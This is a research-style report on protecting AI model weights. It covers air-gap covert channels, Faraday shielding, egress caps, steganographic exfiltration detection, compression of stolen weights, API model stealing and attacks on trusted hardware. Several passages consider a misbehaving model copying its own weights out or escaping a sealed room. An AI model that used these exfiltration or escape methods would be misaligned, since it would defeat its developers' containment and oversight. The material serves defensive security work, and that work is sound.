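Nobody can fully disconnect a model that serves the public, because its users reach it over the internet. The SL5 Network therefore contains nothing that the public can access. Thiergart and colleagues can accept this restriction because the company they have in mind would gain more from using its models for research than from selling access to them. A company that depends on subscriptions could isolate its newest models while developing them, but it would have to put a copy of the weights on connected machines to release them.

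Isolation also slows down ordinary work. Staff have to wait for code to be tested and signed, and for new data to be screened. The protected areas have no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. These delays and restrictions also affect security, because people tend to look for ways around rules they find unbearable.

Training across several sites would probably suffer most. During training, thousands of chips work out small corrections to the model's numbers and share them, often every few seconds. Companies have reason to spread this work over several data centres because one site may not have enough electricity or space. But the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, so companies would have to move any set of corrections too large for the cap by road or air.

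A full set of corrections is about as large as the model itself, so the corrections for a model with one trillion parameters would fit on a single portable drive. The delay is the difficulty, because sites that used to share corrections every few seconds might now do so once a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a daily exchange might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under these rules, and they ask readers for better ideas.

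## Can data leave a disconnected computer, and does a Faraday cage stop it?

All the malware in ESET's count crossed the gap on USB drives. Academic researchers have shown that data can also leave an isolated computer without anyone carrying a drive. A working computer gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, light and heat, and malware already running on it can turn any of these into a covert channel. A Faraday cage blocks some of these channels but has little effect on others.

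### The Ben-Gurion experiments

Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has produced most of the best-known demonstrations since about 2013. In a typical paper, the group shows that malware can use one ordinary part of a computer to send data to a nearby device, and measures how fast and how far the data travels. Most of the papers also propose countermeasures. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) sorts a decade of this work by what carries the data.

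Researchers have studied radio the longest. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson showed that software could make a desktop computer transmit on AM radio, and in 2014 Guri's group presented AirHopper, which sent data to a mobile phone seven metres away. In *RAMBO* (2024) and *Air-Gap Electromagnetic Covert Channel* (2024), Guri reported speeds of 1,000 bits per second from two other radio channels.

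Early work on sending data through sound used loudspeakers, and many secure sites responded by removing them. In 2016 the group demonstrated two methods that need no speakers, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) added another. Removing a part stops the channels that depend on it, but many other parts of a computer also make some noise.

Light can carry data further. The group has sent data using the indicator lights on keyboards, hard drives and routers, and Guri says that a camera can sometimes record such signals from tens or even hundreds of metres away. The camera needs a clear view, so a wall or a covered window blocks the signal. Heat has a much shorter range. BitWhisper, from 2015, used it to pass data between two computers side by side at roughly seven bits an hour.

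Magnetic fields are the channel most relevant to whether shielding works. *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) describes a magnetic channel designed to send data out of a Faraday cage. A related demonstration, MAGNETO, used an ordinary smartphone as the receiver. Putting the phone in a shielded bag did not block the signal, so Guri advises organisations to keep phones, even bagged ones, well away from isolated computers.

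Researchers are still adding to the list. *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver, which suggests that a rule against phones should cover watches too. *SPECTER* (2026), published in October, describes a channel that uses a computer's control over the power it supplies to USB devices. The channel works only with devices that support the necessary controls, and users may notice a charging light, an interruption or a message on the screen. *SPECTER* recommends that defenders monitor these power events, which many probably ignore now.

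The fastest result comes from another group, based mainly at Shandong University in China. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a radio channel with a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second. The group tested monitors from nine manufacturers and 15 video cables. The paper also compares the channel with 15 earlier ones, the fastest of which reached 300,000 bits per second. Most of the figures below come from that comparison.

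| Carrier | Demonstration | Fastest rate, bits per second | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | TrojPix (2026) | 8,100,000 | 208 m |
| Radio | Guri's low-frequency channel (2024) | 1,000 | A nearby phone |
| Radio | AirHopper (2014) | 480 | 7 m |
| Magnetic field | ODINI (2018) | 40 | 1 to 1.5 m |
| Sound | Ultrasound between laptops (2013) | 20 | 19.7 m |
| Light | Keyboard lights (2019) | 3,330 | 9 m |
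| Heat | BitWhisper (2015) | 0.002 | 0.4 m |

A channel's fastest rate and its longest distance often come from different tests, so the two columns of figures shouldn't be read together. The Shandong researchers, for example, measured their peak rate and their 208-metre distance separately (The Hacker News, *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*, 2026).

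In the ODINI study, Guri and colleagues tested transmission from three computers at 1, 10 and 40 bits per second. At 40 bits per second, the data arrived without errors only when the sensor was within about 5 centimetres of the machine. At 20 centimetres, between 20% and 30% of the bits were wrong. At one metre, only the slowest rate was usable, and a fifth of the bits from one computer were still wrong.

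### What the experiments take for granted

All of these demonstrations begin with malicious software already on the isolated computer, so they show how data might leave after the air gap has failed once. They don't show that anyone can break in by radio or sound.

The attacker also needs a receiver within range. ODINI needs a magnetic sensor within about a metre and a half, and in most secure buildings an attacker could place one there only by getting into the room or the one next door. Longer-range channels make it easier to place a receiver, and TrojPix's signal, with a range of 208 metres, could reach one outside the building. Guarding the corridor is therefore a good defence against ODINI but not necessarily against TrojPix.

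Most of the tests also took place in laboratories, on ordinary commercial equipment. Guri and colleagues used two desktop PCs, a laptop, a server and two small computers, none of them built for high security. Machines made for secret work give off weaker signals and contain fewer unnecessary parts, so the published rates are probably too high for the best-defended sites. The results are still relevant to the many organisations that keep sensitive data on ordinary computers.

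The conditions inside the computer are less demanding. ODINI's malware needed no administrator rights, and it worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that operators often use to isolate a program. Isolating a program this way therefore does not necessarily stop such a covert channel. Guri and colleagues doubted that security software could reliably detect the malware, because a lot of legitimate software behaves similarly and would cause false alarms.

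Nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack that sent data across an air gap through one of these channels. ESET had found none by 2021. The real cases in Guri's own 2024 survey involve USB drives and insiders such as Edward Snowden. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (July 2026) still contrasted TrojPix with the USB drives common in actual attacks.

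In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware, nicknamed BadBIOS, that seemed to communicate between computers by ultrasound, but other researchers never confirmed it. Documents that Snowden leaked describe Cottonmouth, a US National Security Agency (NSA) product that hid a radio transmitter inside a USB connector so that operators could reach software on an isolated computer. Cottonmouth used added hardware rather than the computer's own parts, but it shows that at least one intelligence agency thought a wireless route across an air gap was worth building.

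The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because a radio or magnetic signal leaves no record on a network. If a state had used such a channel successfully, the public might well not know. Still, attackers have probably usually found USB drives and people easier.

### How long would it take to send a model?

Transfer time is file size divided by rate. For a one-terabyte model at ODINI's best rate, the sum is

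8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 40 bits per second = 2 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 6,300 years. This assumes that the sensor stays within a few centimetres of the computer and that nothing interrupts the transfer. From a metre away, it would take about 40 times as long.

TrojPix's peak rate is about 200,000 times that of ODINI, so it is no longer true that all covert channels are too slow for large files. But TrojPix needs a monitor that is switched on and connected by a digital video cable, and it relies on radio, which shielding can block. The countermeasures SC Media lists are fibre-optic video links, shielding for sensitive areas and, most importantly, keeping malware off the computer.

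For the slower channels, the realistic targets are short secrets. Guri and colleagues mention passwords, encryption keys and text.

### What a Faraday cage blocks

A radio wave consists of rapidly changing electric and magnetic fields. When the wave meets a sheet of metal, it drives electric currents in the surface, and these currents create fields that cancel most of the wave on the far side. This works in both directions, so a metal enclosure keeps signals from getting in or out. A mesh also works if its holes are much smaller than the wavelength.

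This makes a Faraday cage a good defence against AirHopper, RAMBO, TrojPix and the other radio channels. Guri and colleagues, who set out to bypass such cages, agree that shielding blocks most air-gap covert channels. Solid metal walls also block light and some sound, but a mesh cage blocks neither.

Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through ordinary metal nearly unaffected, because the currents that cancel a field are weaker when it changes more slowly. A constant field produces no currents at all, which is why a compass still works inside a Faraday cage. Guri and colleagues calculated that, at the frequencies ODINI uses, below 50 cycles per second, a closed metal box with walls between 0.5 and 3 millimetres thick would weaken the magnetic field by no more than 5 decibels, a reduction of less than half.

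The researchers also tried the method with a desktop PC inside a Faraday cage. A sensor one metre from the computer picked up a test signal a little under twice as strong as the background noise. This confirms that the field gets through the cage, but it is weaker evidence that an attack would be practical, because detecting a steady signal is much easier than receiving a long file without errors.

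Blocking low-frequency magnetic fields takes thick walls or special alloys such as mu-metal, which gives the field an easier path around the protected space. Rooms built this way have several layers of metal, weigh several tonnes and are expensive, and even they don't block the lowest frequencies well. Guri and colleagues consider such shielding impractical except for special military or scientific purposes. A site can instead mask the signal with a stronger magnetic field, or keep any device that could receive it away from the computer. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves only an eighth of it.

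### From wartime cipher machines to TEMPEST

Governments have worried about signals leaking from equipment since at least the Second World War. According to an internal NSA history declassified in 2007, an engineer working with an American cipher machine at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1943 noticed that an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory showed spikes whenever the machine operated. The spikes revealed the message it was encrypting. TEMPEST later became the US government's code name for studying and controlling such leaks, and the term now also refers to the protective standards.

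The subject stayed mostly secret until 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck published the first open paper on it. He had read the contents of a computer screen from tens of metres away with equipment that cost about $15. This required no planted software, because the screen leaked its contents during normal use.

TEMPEST strictly refers to such unintentional signals, which are side channels. A document that the NSA partly declassified in 1999 defines a separate code name, TEAPOT, for signals that an attacker deliberately provokes. The US government had therefore been thinking about the type of attack in Guri's papers long before his group started work.

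The standards use both metal shielding and distance. They limit what equipment may give off, and NATO's rules also divide sites into zones according to which electronic devices are allowed there. A computer whose emissions are too strong for one room may be acceptable in another with a wide guarded area around it. A defender following these rules only has to make sure that any signal is too weak to use by the time it reaches a place the defender doesn't control.

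### Shielding an AI data centre

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply the same approach to AI. They want every machine with network access to the protected models or secrets to be in a room whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, built to the physical standards the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. The room also needs radio shielding, and dedicated power conditioning to prevent anyone from learning anything by analysing the power line. All equipment has to be wired, with any wireless parts removed or disabled.

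The machines that work directly with the most sensitive weights would get a second layer of shielding from racks that meet an NSA specification. The draft also covers sound and light, which a radio shield might not block. The rooms must be soundproof enough to prevent eavesdropping and may not have windows unless a safety code requires them. Any required window must not open and must block both radio and light.

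A data centre is hard to enclose in a Faraday cage because so much has to pass through the walls. A single rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, and nearly all of that power turns into heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the room. Data cables, fire-suppression pipes and staff doors also need openings. Each opening can let radio waves through, and a metal wire can carry a signal out of the enclosure. In 2018 Guri's group demonstrated this with PowerHammer, which sent up to 1,000 bits per second along a computer's power line.

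Engineers protect these openings by putting filters on power lines, covering air vents with metal honeycomb and carrying data over glass fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity. Thiergart and colleagues require every opening for power, ventilation or fire suppression to preserve the barrier. They allow traffic from the machines that hold the weights to leave the room only through hardened conduits or alarmed cables, even when encrypted. They want builders to include the shielding from the start wherever possible, since adding it to a finished data centre would be much harder.

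Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much the racks must weaken a signal, and they are considering a less demanding version of the NSA specification. They also have not decided how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several protected rooms share. They ask whether a company that certifies its own rooms can offer as much assurance as a government inspection would. A shielded room with one badly fitted filter may look like a good one, so who certifies the room could matter as much as the thickness of the metal.

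### Neither sealed nor useless

A Faraday cage blocks radio signals, but people who believe it seals a computer overlook the other ways data can leave. It can't stop data from travelling over a network cable that somebody has connected on purpose, or an engineer from leaving with a drive. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through it, and signals can escape along a badly filtered power line. A policy that only required AI companies to shield their server rooms would protect against attacks that nobody has publicly confirmed, but not against the common ones.

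Air gaps are still useful despite Guri's findings. Without an internet connection to exploit, an attacker has to get malware inside, find another way to get data out and usually place a receiver nearby. Guri and colleagues call their attack complicated, though "not beyond the capability of motivated and capable attackers". That is a good reason for SL5 to include shielding, but not for reconnecting the computer. Guri's survey recommends adding other defences to isolation, including physical access controls and staff training.

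The balance changes somewhat if the danger is the AI model itself. A thief has to work hard to get hostile software onto an isolated machine, but a misbehaving model is already there, as in Bostrom's scenario of an AI in a Faraday cage. The model would still need permission to run suitable code, and something outside would have to be listening. The researchers in these experiments controlled both ends of the channel, which a model inside a sealed room would not. Their results are therefore of little use for judging how likely such an escape is, but they support Bostrom's view that a cage should be one precaution among several.

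It is fairly clear that most organisations should start by controlling drives, software and visitors' devices. This addresses the attacks that have actually happened, and it also removes the malware or the receiver that nearly every covert channel needs. Radio shielding makes sense next for a site that expects a state to attack it. Magnetic shielding is a much lower priority, and it isn't worth installing while staff can still bring smartwatches into the server room.

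## Does the size of a model protect it from being copied?

Model weights are far larger than most of what thieves steal, so they take much longer to copy over a slow connection. An intruder can copy a password or a folder of emails in seconds over almost any connection, but sending a one-terabyte model through the magnetic signals that pass through a Faraday cage would take thousands of years. Security engineers therefore like to protect AI models with an egress limit, which deliberately slows the network connection. Popular discussion of containment seldom mentions this defence.

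Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that if a data centre's physical security is perfect, stolen weights have to leave through its internet connection. The connection's speed then limits how fast anyone can steal them. For a one-terabyte model, the shortest possible time (file size divided by rate) is about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 93 days at 1 megabit per second and 2.5 years at 100 kilobits per second. These minimum times apply even to an intruder who has taken over every computer in the building, and to a model that tries to copy itself out.

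### From a blog post to a hardware limit

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out an idea that specialists already knew. At its most ambitious, a company would keep the total data its servers send out during a model's working life below the size of the model. Even an attacker with full control of the servers could then never get the whole file out over the network. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply leave attackers with no option but physical theft, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without that guarantee.

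Later in 2024, RAND made an output limit one of three recommended ways for staff to work with weights at SL3. The other two are restricting staff to a narrow set of vetted functions and having them work in an isolated room. Under the output limit, researchers may run any code on the machine that holds the weights, but the total output per year must stay below a set fraction of the weights' size, for example 1%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, or about 2,500 bits per second. Copying the whole file at that rate would take a century.

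RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. Taking out a terabyte would take one researcher 83 years, but only 20 months with all 50 accounts. That combined rate is far looser than a limit of 1% a year, so the limit on the total matters more than the limit on each person.

Anthropic put a version of the idea into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls that limit the flow of data out of the environments holding its weights. The company singled out this measure, among more than 100 new ones, as experimental. It gave no figure for the limit but expected to lower it until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights without being noticed. One early benefit was that the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems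 and why, which also made intruders easier to detect. The measures as a whole were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically.

Anthropic's version depends on somebody noticing unusual traffic and blocking it. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that holds "even if attempts go undetected", enforced by hardware that physically can't send data any faster. They say each company should set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. To stay under it, a company could remove a model's written reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or move systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area.

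### A popular model sends out its own size in days

The main difficulty with limiting outbound data is that a company has to send answers to its customers. Suppose a service sends 100 billion tokens a day. At about 4 bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model equals only 2.5 days of ordinary traffic. The connection has to carry 37 megabits per second on average, and more at busy times, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would shut out most customers.

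The example is plausible. Greenblatt cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Traffic has probably grown a lot since.

Greenblatt argued on economic grounds that the two quantities should stay fairly close. A company that planned to generate far more text than it had trained a model on would usually do better to spend more on training. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters. The service in the example would send out 18 trillion tokens in six months, which fits the argument quite well, but those tokens come to 72 terabytes, or 72 times the size of the model. The argument is also weaker for cheaper models, which companies often design to produce enormous amounts of text.

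A commenter on the post at LessWrong, an online forum, showed that the time needed to leak a model depends on how many people use it. If each conversation leaked 128 bytes, a 0.64-terabyte model would take more than 40 years to leak at 10 million conversations a month, but only about five months at a billion. A reply said that a "core assumption" of the method is that the total data flowing out and the weights are similar in size.

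In practice, a thief could not use all of the outgoing traffic, because customers would complain if they received gibberish instead of answers. Theft would therefore take longer than 2.5 days, but the cap alone isn't enough to work out how much longer. Researchers have tried to make theft harder by shrinking the legitimate traffic and by checking it.

### Making the answers smaller

Some of the traffic doesn't have to leave, because customers already have their own prompts and a company can keep a model's reasoning and rejected drafts inside. For the answers that do have to leave, Greenblatt proposed two data centres. The inner one runs the strong model, and the outer one serves customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate.

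The weaker model gives a probability for every possible next token. With a standard technique called arithmetic coding, the inner data centre can use these probabilities to give likely tokens very short codes, and the outer one can use the same probabilities to decode them. A token with probability *p* takes up about

−log₂ *p* bits.

Sending a token takes 1 bit if the weaker model gave it a 50% chance, and about 0.014 bits if the model gave it a 99% chance. The two data centres therefore use most of their capacity where the strong model differs from the weak one.

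Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible but optimistic. At that rate, the service in the example would send 1.25 gigabytes a day instead of 400, and its output over six months would total less than a quarter of the model's size. That would be enough for the ambitious guarantee. An experiment by Fabien Roger, included in the post, got below 1 bit per token with small models, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, sending out the whole model would take 80 days of traffic instead of 2.5, which is a large improvement but not enough for the guarantee.

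In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (April 2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues studied how far an answer can be compressed if customers don't need the exact words. Rinberg introduced the paper by returning to Greenblatt's post. When the researchers had a model rewrite its answer briefly and then compressed the rewrite, the result took up about 3% of the original space. That would reduce the example's 400 gigabytes a day to 12, about the same as compressing to 1 bit per token.

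Their more radical method works like Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, tries a problem and asks yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku then revises its solution. A copy of Haiku on the customer's side can reproduce the questions, so only the answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each. Ten answers take up 0.06% to 0.4% of the space of a full reply from Opus.

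The researchers tested this on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, ten answers were enough for Haiku to solve 23% to 72% in the easier sets and 7% to 38% in the harder ones.

Much of this gain seems to come from giving the small model another try. When the researchers had Haiku answer its own questions, it recovered nearly as many problems as it did with Opus's answers. Depending on the set, the share recovered with Opus's answers ranged from about 4 percentage points lower to 9 points higher. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 such problems, on which Haiku alone reached 67%. A company that sent its customers only ten bits per question would be selling them something much closer to Haiku than to Opus. The brief rewrites look more useful for now, at least where customers don't mind a shorter answer.

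### Checking the answers for hidden data

Someone who controls a company's servers could hide parts of the weights in normal-looking replies, a technique called steganography. In 2024, Karvonen proposed having a language model flag replies to which it assigns a low probability. This takes little compute and would catch crude attempts, but it can miss data hidden in natural-sounding text.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) looked for a stricter check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model usually chooses each token by a random draw that depends on a starting number called a seed. A separate trusted server that has the prompt, the reply and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have produced at each step. If somebody has altered the reply to carry hidden data, some of its tokens will probably not match.

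The server can't require an exact match, because tiny rounding differences can change a computer's reply even without tampering. The researchers measured how much replies vary for this reason and calculated how much information a thief could hide within that variation. They tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

For the largest of these, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic without being detected, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In the researchers' example of a one-terabyte model whose service sends out a terabyte a day, the shortest time for a theft rises from about one day to more than 200. For the service that sends 400 gigabytes a day, the same factor would lengthen the shortest theft from 2.5 days to about 500.

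The extra computing is fairly modest, since a model can process a finished reply 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write one. The burden of false alarms is harder to judge, because the paper's abstract gives a rate below 1% while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. For a service with billions of tokens to check, that difference could determine whether staff can investigate the alarms at all.

The method also needs a checking server that the thief hasn't taken over, so the researchers want it on separate hardware with separate software. It detects only replies that the model would not normally have produced. If a model had learned to give away its own weights, the server would repeat the calculation, get the same reply and find nothing wrong. Against an outside thief, though, this is probably the most promising of the additions to a simple cap, because it doesn't change the customers' answers.

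### Making the stolen file smaller

Thieves can also compress the weights, and RAND warned in 2024 that a model often still works well with only 4 bits for each parameter. It also warned that the theft of even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. It advised companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 and still recover most of its abilities afterwards, enough to cut the time a theft takes from months to days. The researchers demonstrated the 16-fold reduction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The evidence for the higher figure is less direct, although it suggests that larger models may be easier to shrink.

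Brown and colleagues started from models that use two bytes for each parameter. The one-terabyte example model uses only one, so the same results would make it 8 to 50 times smaller, or between 125 and 20 gigabytes. The table gives the shortest transfer times for each size.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full model, 1 terabyte | 125 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
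| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 4 months | 19 days |
| 1% of the full model per year | 100 years | 12.5 years | 2 years |

RAND's tenfold margin would roughly cover the 16-fold result but not the 100-fold one. A cap of 1 megabit per second, which seemed to give a company three months to notice a theft, might give it only a couple of days. RAND's limit of 1% a year still holds up well, because a two-year-old model has usually lost much of its value. But RAND meant that limit for researchers working with the weights, and a busy public service could not come close to meeting it.

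Brown and colleagues also compared three defences. A company could make its weights harder to compress, or keep rearranging them so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. It could also add a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that lets the owner show later where a stolen copy came from. They found all three promising and recommended the watermark most strongly, because it was cheap and fairly hard to remove. A watermark can't prevent or undo a theft, but it might well discourage a rival company from selling a stolen model. It would do little against a state that used one in secret.

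### What has to be true for a cap to work

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if it covers every way out. A data centre also sends out logs, backups and maintenance traffic, all of which must count towards the limit. Greenblatt imagined a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and data, with several independent meters on the outgoing cable. Even there, a company would have to allow for slow physical channels and for staff who carry data out.

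How the limit is enforced also matters. If it is a setting in a router, an intruder who takes over the router can raise it. This is why RAND calls for hardware enforcement at SL4, and why Greenblatt wanted a cable that physically can't carry more than a set amount. A fixed limit is a nuisance when the company needs to move a model to another site, so staff will probably ask for exceptions.

The legitimate output must also be much smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls if it is false. The assumption is easier to meet in their SL5 Network, which doesn't serve the public. A company that uses its model only for research can send out short results and keep the rest inside. For a company with hundreds of millions of customers, a cap on output is better seen as a way to slow a thief while security staff look for signs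 of the theft.

Those staff may need more time to detect an intruder than a cap gives them. GoldenJackal, the spying group that used USB drives to reach isolated computers, repeatedly attacked one European government organisation over nearly two years. A cap that delays the theft by three months is of little use to a company that takes longer than that to detect an intruder.

Greenblatt notes that an intruder who can't take the weights could still run the model on the company's own machines without monitoring, which would be less harmful than a stolen copy but still a serious problem. A thief may also want research secrets, which are much smaller than weights. According to a later RAND report on protecting these secrets, they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a screen someone else can see.

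RAND says its rate-limiting approach may also become unworkable if much smaller models gain abilities that would be dangerous to spread. An attacker could copy a 10-gigabyte model over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a day, even without compressing it.

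## What can an outsider learn without copying the weights?

A locked room and an egress limit protect the file that holds a model's weights. But a model earns money only while it is in use, and then its owner has to send answers to strangers over networks that other companies run, often from machines in other companies' buildings. Outsiders can study the answers, the network traffic and the machines without access to the weights. They have worked out part of a commercial model this way, and the subject of a stranger's chat.

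### Part of a commercial model for under $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a paying customer could work out some of a model's weights from its replies. They sent queries through the API, the interface that software developers use to connect their programs to a model, without breaking into any system or getting help from an insider.

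They recovered the model's last layer. A language model does most of its work on a list of internal numbers, and the last layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has *h* numbers and the vocabulary has *l* tokens, the layer is a table of *l* × *h* weights. The researchers also tried their method on LLaMA 65B, an openly available model from Meta, where

32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights,

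or about 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Someone who recovers this layer still lacks the other 99.6%.

Extracting the whole layer cost $4 in queries for ada and $12 for babbage, two small OpenAI models that were already old. The researchers also learned the models' width (*h*), which OpenAI had never confirmed. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only the width, at a cost of $200 and $800. They did not extract the full layer, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and they kept the width secret at OpenAI's request.

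Each recovered layer was the true layer multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, so it was not an exact copy. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can work out this matrix from the replies of a model of this type alone. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but the result mattered because it was the first time anyone had taken precise weights from a commercial language model through its public interface.

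OpenAI had agreed to the experiment in advance and confirmed the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. The leak depended on optional settings for developers. OpenAI and Google have since changed these settings to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, so the 2024 prices no longer apply. The changes also hurt developers who had legitimate uses for the settings. Another group, Finlayson and colleagues, discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so it would probably not have stayed secret for long.

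Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get beyond one layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and finds that replies can reveal whether the model passes its information through a bottleneck there, and how narrow it is. An outsider therefore learns something about the model's shape, but none of the deeper layer's weights. Researchers can copy an entire neural network from its answers, but only if the network is small and has a simpler design.

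### The topic of an encrypted chat

Chatbot services encrypt their traffic, so someone watching the network can't read the words but can see the size and arrival time of each encrypted message. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as they write it, which produces a long series of sizes and times.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), who both work at Microsoft, tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this series reveals what a user is asking about. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and would need no access to the user's device or the company's servers. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent these to 28 commercial models along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two groups apart by the traffic alone.

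The attack worked well on most of the models. On a standard measure of how well a classifier finds its target without false alarms, where 100% is perfect, it scored above 98% against 17 of the 28. It scored 82% to 84% against Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% against Amazon's Nova models, possibly because those services send tokens in larger groups. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, a watcher could pick out 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models.

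The claim of "no false alarms" is hard to establish with a sample of this size. Even if the software had made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, a watcher would get two or three false alarms for every conversation about money laundering, while missing at least four-fifths of those conversations. An alarm would be poor evidence against any one person, but a government that only wanted a list of people to look at more closely might be satisfied. The researchers also found that accuracy rose with more training data, which a state could easily collect.

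The researchers tried three defences: adding random padding to messages, sending tokens in groups and inserting dummy messages. Each made the topic harder to guess, but none hid it completely. Providers introduced initial countermeasures after the researchers told them about the problem.

*Whisper Leak* also describes earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, who used message sizes to reconstruct plausible sentences from a chatbot's answers. These attacks expose the users, not the weights. Those users may include an AI company's own researchers if they reach an internal model over a link that somebody else can watch. Padding would help protect them, but padding and dummy messages use up the outgoing capacity that an egress limit is meant to keep small.

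### Processors that should keep out their owner

When an AI company rents machines, their owners may be able to read its data. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts favoured, is supposed to prevent this by letting only the processor decrypt the data. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement that lets a remote customer check that the protection is switched on.

In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reported that it requires physical access to the server and a device placed between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Two similar attacks had come out weeks before.

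The researchers obtained cryptographic keys from fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, they could also defeat the confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips and run AI workloads without protection while the attestation still looked valid.

For model weights, the forged attestation is probably the more serious result. A developer might send its weights to a rented machine, relying on the attestation as proof that the owner can't read them. A dishonest owner with a signing key could forge that proof for an unprotected machine. The owner wouldn't need to break in anywhere, because it has unlimited access to its own servers. The researchers demonstrated this on their own equipment, and the published accounts don't describe anyone using it to steal a commercial model.

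According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD replied that it "does not plan to provide mitigations", because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel didn't intend to issue any either, according to SC Media. AMD's position is consistent with its technical paper, which had already excluded such attacks. But a customer who hears that a chip protects data from the cloud provider may easily forget that the provider's staff have physical access to it.

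In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues identify the same gap in current AI chips, whose makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection, so a weakness in one can expose the other. They want AI chips that control their own memory, resist tampering and run only approved code. Chips take years to develop, so they urge AI companies to press manufacturers for these features while the next generation is still being designed.

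Another gap would remain even if nobody touched the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current chips can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, promising because its security doesn't depend on the main processor. Confidential computing is useful against a remote intruder who has taken over a server's software, but until something like Ascend-CC is on sale, the company still needs a guarded room and people it trusts inside.

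### Has anyone taken a whole model this way?

Side channels can reveal model weights. A history of confidential computing on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights from protected hardware by observing its encrypted data. The entry doesn't name any commercial model whose weights were extracted. Carlini and colleagues also mention a 2020 result by Wei and colleagues, in which an attacker who shared a server with a model could learn the size of every hidden layer but not the weights themselves.

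None of these works reports the theft of a complete frontier model. Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer, McDonald and Bar Or inferred conversation topics, and TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys. The keys are the most worrying because a stolen key can enable a much larger theft, whereas nobody has shown how to build a model from stolen layers. We can't rule out from the public record that a state has secretly succeeded, but for a thief who wants the entire file, an ordinary break-in or a dishonest employee is probably a better option.

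### Training a new model on the answers

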